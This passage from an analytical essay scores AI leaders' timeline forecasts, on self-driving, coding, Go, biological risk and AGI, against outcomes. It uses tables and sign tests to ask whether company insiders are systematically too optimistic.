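A generous reading of the forecast is that the risk would become too serious for a careful developer to dismiss. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company wasn't sure the model was dangerous but felt it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

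Tests done on computers rather than in a laboratory support him more strongly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI roughly quadrupled novices' odds of answering correctly, raising their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On a difficult virology test, their average score rose from 5% to 28%.

On this reading, Amodei's forecast was met on time, since Anthropic acted two months before the forecast period began. The weakness of this reading is that Anthropic both made the forecast and decided when the risk had become serious.

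Another forecast in the same testimony fails the rule. Amodei suggested that within two to three years AI might produce "extraordinary insights in broad swaths of many science and engineering disciplines". The mathematical results of 2026 were extraordinary, but "broad swaths of many" disciplines is too vague to check.

### Why Aschenbrenner's essay is left out

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, contains some of the most specific forecasts of its time. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI before publishing it, so he counts as an outsider. His main claim, that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", isn't due yet.

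Some of his other forecasts have also come due. He expected AI revenue to reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. He was on time if he meant the whole industry, because OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate by July, but too early if he meant one company, because Todd puts Anthropic, the largest, at around $65 billion in September. Companies spent even more on data centres than he had projected. His clearest mistake was expecting freely downloadable models to fall far behind the best private ones. In mid-2026 they were only about three to six months behind.

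### The scorecard

The table gives lead times and errors in months. Where AI had not reached the target, the error runs to 5 December 2026 or to the latest evidence, and "growing" means the error is not yet final. Where a forecaster named only a year, the error runs from the end of that year.

| Forecaster and date | Target | Lead time | Strict reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu, Microsoft, 2007 | Champion-level Go machine | 120 | On time (about −12) | On time (about −12) |
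| Hassabis, DeepMind, February 2015 | Go at the level Deep Blue reached in chess | 10 to 22 | On time (0) | On time (0) |
| Hinton, Google, 2016 | AI better than radiologists | 60 | Late (+59, growing) | Late (+59, growing) |
| Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | Self-driven trip from Los Angeles to New York | 14 | Late (+97) | Late (+97) |
| Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | Cars that need no attention from a driver | 20 | Late (+71, growing) | Late (+71, growing) |
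| Amodei, Anthropic, July 2023 | AI supplies the missing steps for misusing biology | 24 to 36 | Unresolved | On time (−2) |
| Musk, xAI, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | 21 | Late (+11, growing) | Late (+11, growing) |
| Amodei, Anthropic, November 2024 | 90% on SWE-bench | 12 | Late (+3 to +7) | On time (about 0), allowing for faulty tasks |
| Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | Agents join the workforce | 12 | Late (no agreed arrival date) | On time (0), in programming |
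| Musk, Tesla, January 2025 | Unsupervised driving in Texas | 11 | Late (up to +9) | Late (up to +9) |
| Altman, OpenAI, February 2025 | A given level of AI gets ten times cheaper each year | 12 | Late (+5) | On time (−1) |
| Altman, OpenAI, February 2025 | World's best competitive programmer | 10 | Late (at least +1) | On time (−3), in one contest |
| Amodei, Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 3 to 6 | Late (+10 to +14) | Late (+3 to +8) |
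| Schrittwieser, Anthropic, 2025 | AI works alone for a full day | About 9 | Late (at least +3) | On time, on easily checked software |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Automated research intern | 11 | Late (at least +1), if it must work alone | On time (0), with human direction |

Hsu's forecast counts as on time even though he got the method wrong. Hassabis's counts only if the milestone is the win over Lee Sedol in 2016. His forecast would be late if the milestone were superhuman play, which Katja Grace dates to 2017.

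On the strict reading, 12 of the 14 resolved forecasts were late (86%), two were on time (14%), and none were early. On the generous reading, six of 15 were late (40%), nine were on time (60%), and none were early.

The results differ sharply by kind of target:

| Kind of target | Forecasts | Late, strict reading | Late, generous reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, tests and prices | 5 | 3 | 0 |
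| Professional work | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Driving | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| General intelligence and biological risk | 2 | 1, with 1 unresolved | 1 |

This fits the target view, but Musk made all three driving forecasts, so the table can't separate the difficulty of driving from his habit of overpromising. Without his four rows, the share of late forecasts falls from 40% to 18% (two of 11) on the generous reading, but only from 86% to 80% on the strict one.

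Averaging the errors would give a worse picture, because Musk's first two driving forecasts and Hinton's account for 227 months of lateness, while no other forecast in the table was more than 14 months late. Todd concluded from the previous 18 months that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to expect anything promised in six months to take six to 18. Most of the forecasts made since 2023 fit this rule. Musk's forecast of a drive across the country doesn't fit it, because the drive took almost eight times as long as he had said.

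### Could the lateness be chance?

A forecaster with no bias should be too early about as often as too late, like a fair coin. A sign test uses only the direction of each error and calculates how often a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided. Suppose that 8 of 12 errors were late. There are 4,096 equally likely sequences of 12 tosses, and the number with 8, 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads is:

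495 + 220 + 66 + 12 + 1 = 794

794 / 4,096 ≈ 19%

Chance would produce such a result about one time in five, so 8 out of 12 would be weak evidence of bias.

Forecasts that were on time have an error of zero, and the usual practice is to drop them. The strict reading then leaves 12 late forecasts and none early, which has a probability of 1 in 4,096. The generous reading leaves six late and none early, which has a probability of 1 in 64. Both results look like strong evidence of optimism bias.

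Nine of the 15 forecasts are deadlines, which AI can miss but can't beat, so they can't be used to test whether late and early results are equally likely. Only the six central estimates can (those of Hassabis, Amodei's three, Musk's on general AI and Altman's on prices). On the strict reading, four of these were late and none was early. If late and early were equally likely, that would happen 1 time in 16, or about 6%. On the generous reading, two were late and none was early, which would happen a quarter of the time.

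Rémi Coulom, whose Go forecast was about eight years too cautious, is a borderline case. He sold his own Go program, but the table excludes him because he didn't work at a company like DeepMind. Counting him as an insider gives four late and one early on the strict reading and raises the probability from 6% to 19%.

The deadlines need a different test: whether forecasters met as many as their confidence implied. If they were 75% sure of each of the nine deadlines, they should have met about seven. They met five on the generous reading and one on the strict reading. Altman hedged two of the forecasts with "may" and "maybe", and OpenAI warned that it might fail to build its intern, so 75% is probably too high for those three. It is too low for Hinton, who called his forecast "completely obvious".

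Both tests also assume that the forecasts are independent, which they are not. Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders made 11 of the 15, and a person who is too optimistic once is likely to be too optimistic again. Many of the recent forecasts also depended on the same advances in language models. If each person is counted only once among the central estimates, then under the strict reading three forecasters were late (Musk, Amodei and Altman) and none were early, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

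The sample is also incomplete. The rule fixes which forecasts qualify, but someone still has to find them, and famous misses are easier to find than modest forecasts that came true with little notice. Cautious forecasts are especially hard to find, and the OpenAI researchers who doubted that AI would win olympiad gold in 2025 said so publicly only afterwards. As a result, the table has no row for mathematics, the field where AI has most exceeded expectations.

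### Forecasts that are not yet due

Several more forecasts reach their deadlines at the end of December 2026. Altman's forecast of "novel insights" will be met on time. *2025 in AI predictions* records two others that are likely to be late. Musk said that "digital superintelligence", smarter than any human at anything, would arrive in 2026 "for sure" if it hadn't in 2025. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft expected AI that could act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026.

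OpenAI said in November 2025 that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond. Within about six months an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI achieved more in 2026 than OpenAI had expected, which makes this the best published example of an AI company being too cautious about its own field. The table can include this forecast before 2028 only if it also includes the other forecasts for 2028 that AI has not yet met.

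Only Hsu and Hinton looked more than three years ahead, so the table provides the least evidence about long forecasts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that many of the predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's collection put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, and that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's. A forecast of that length made in 2016, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, won't fall due until 2031 at the earliest.
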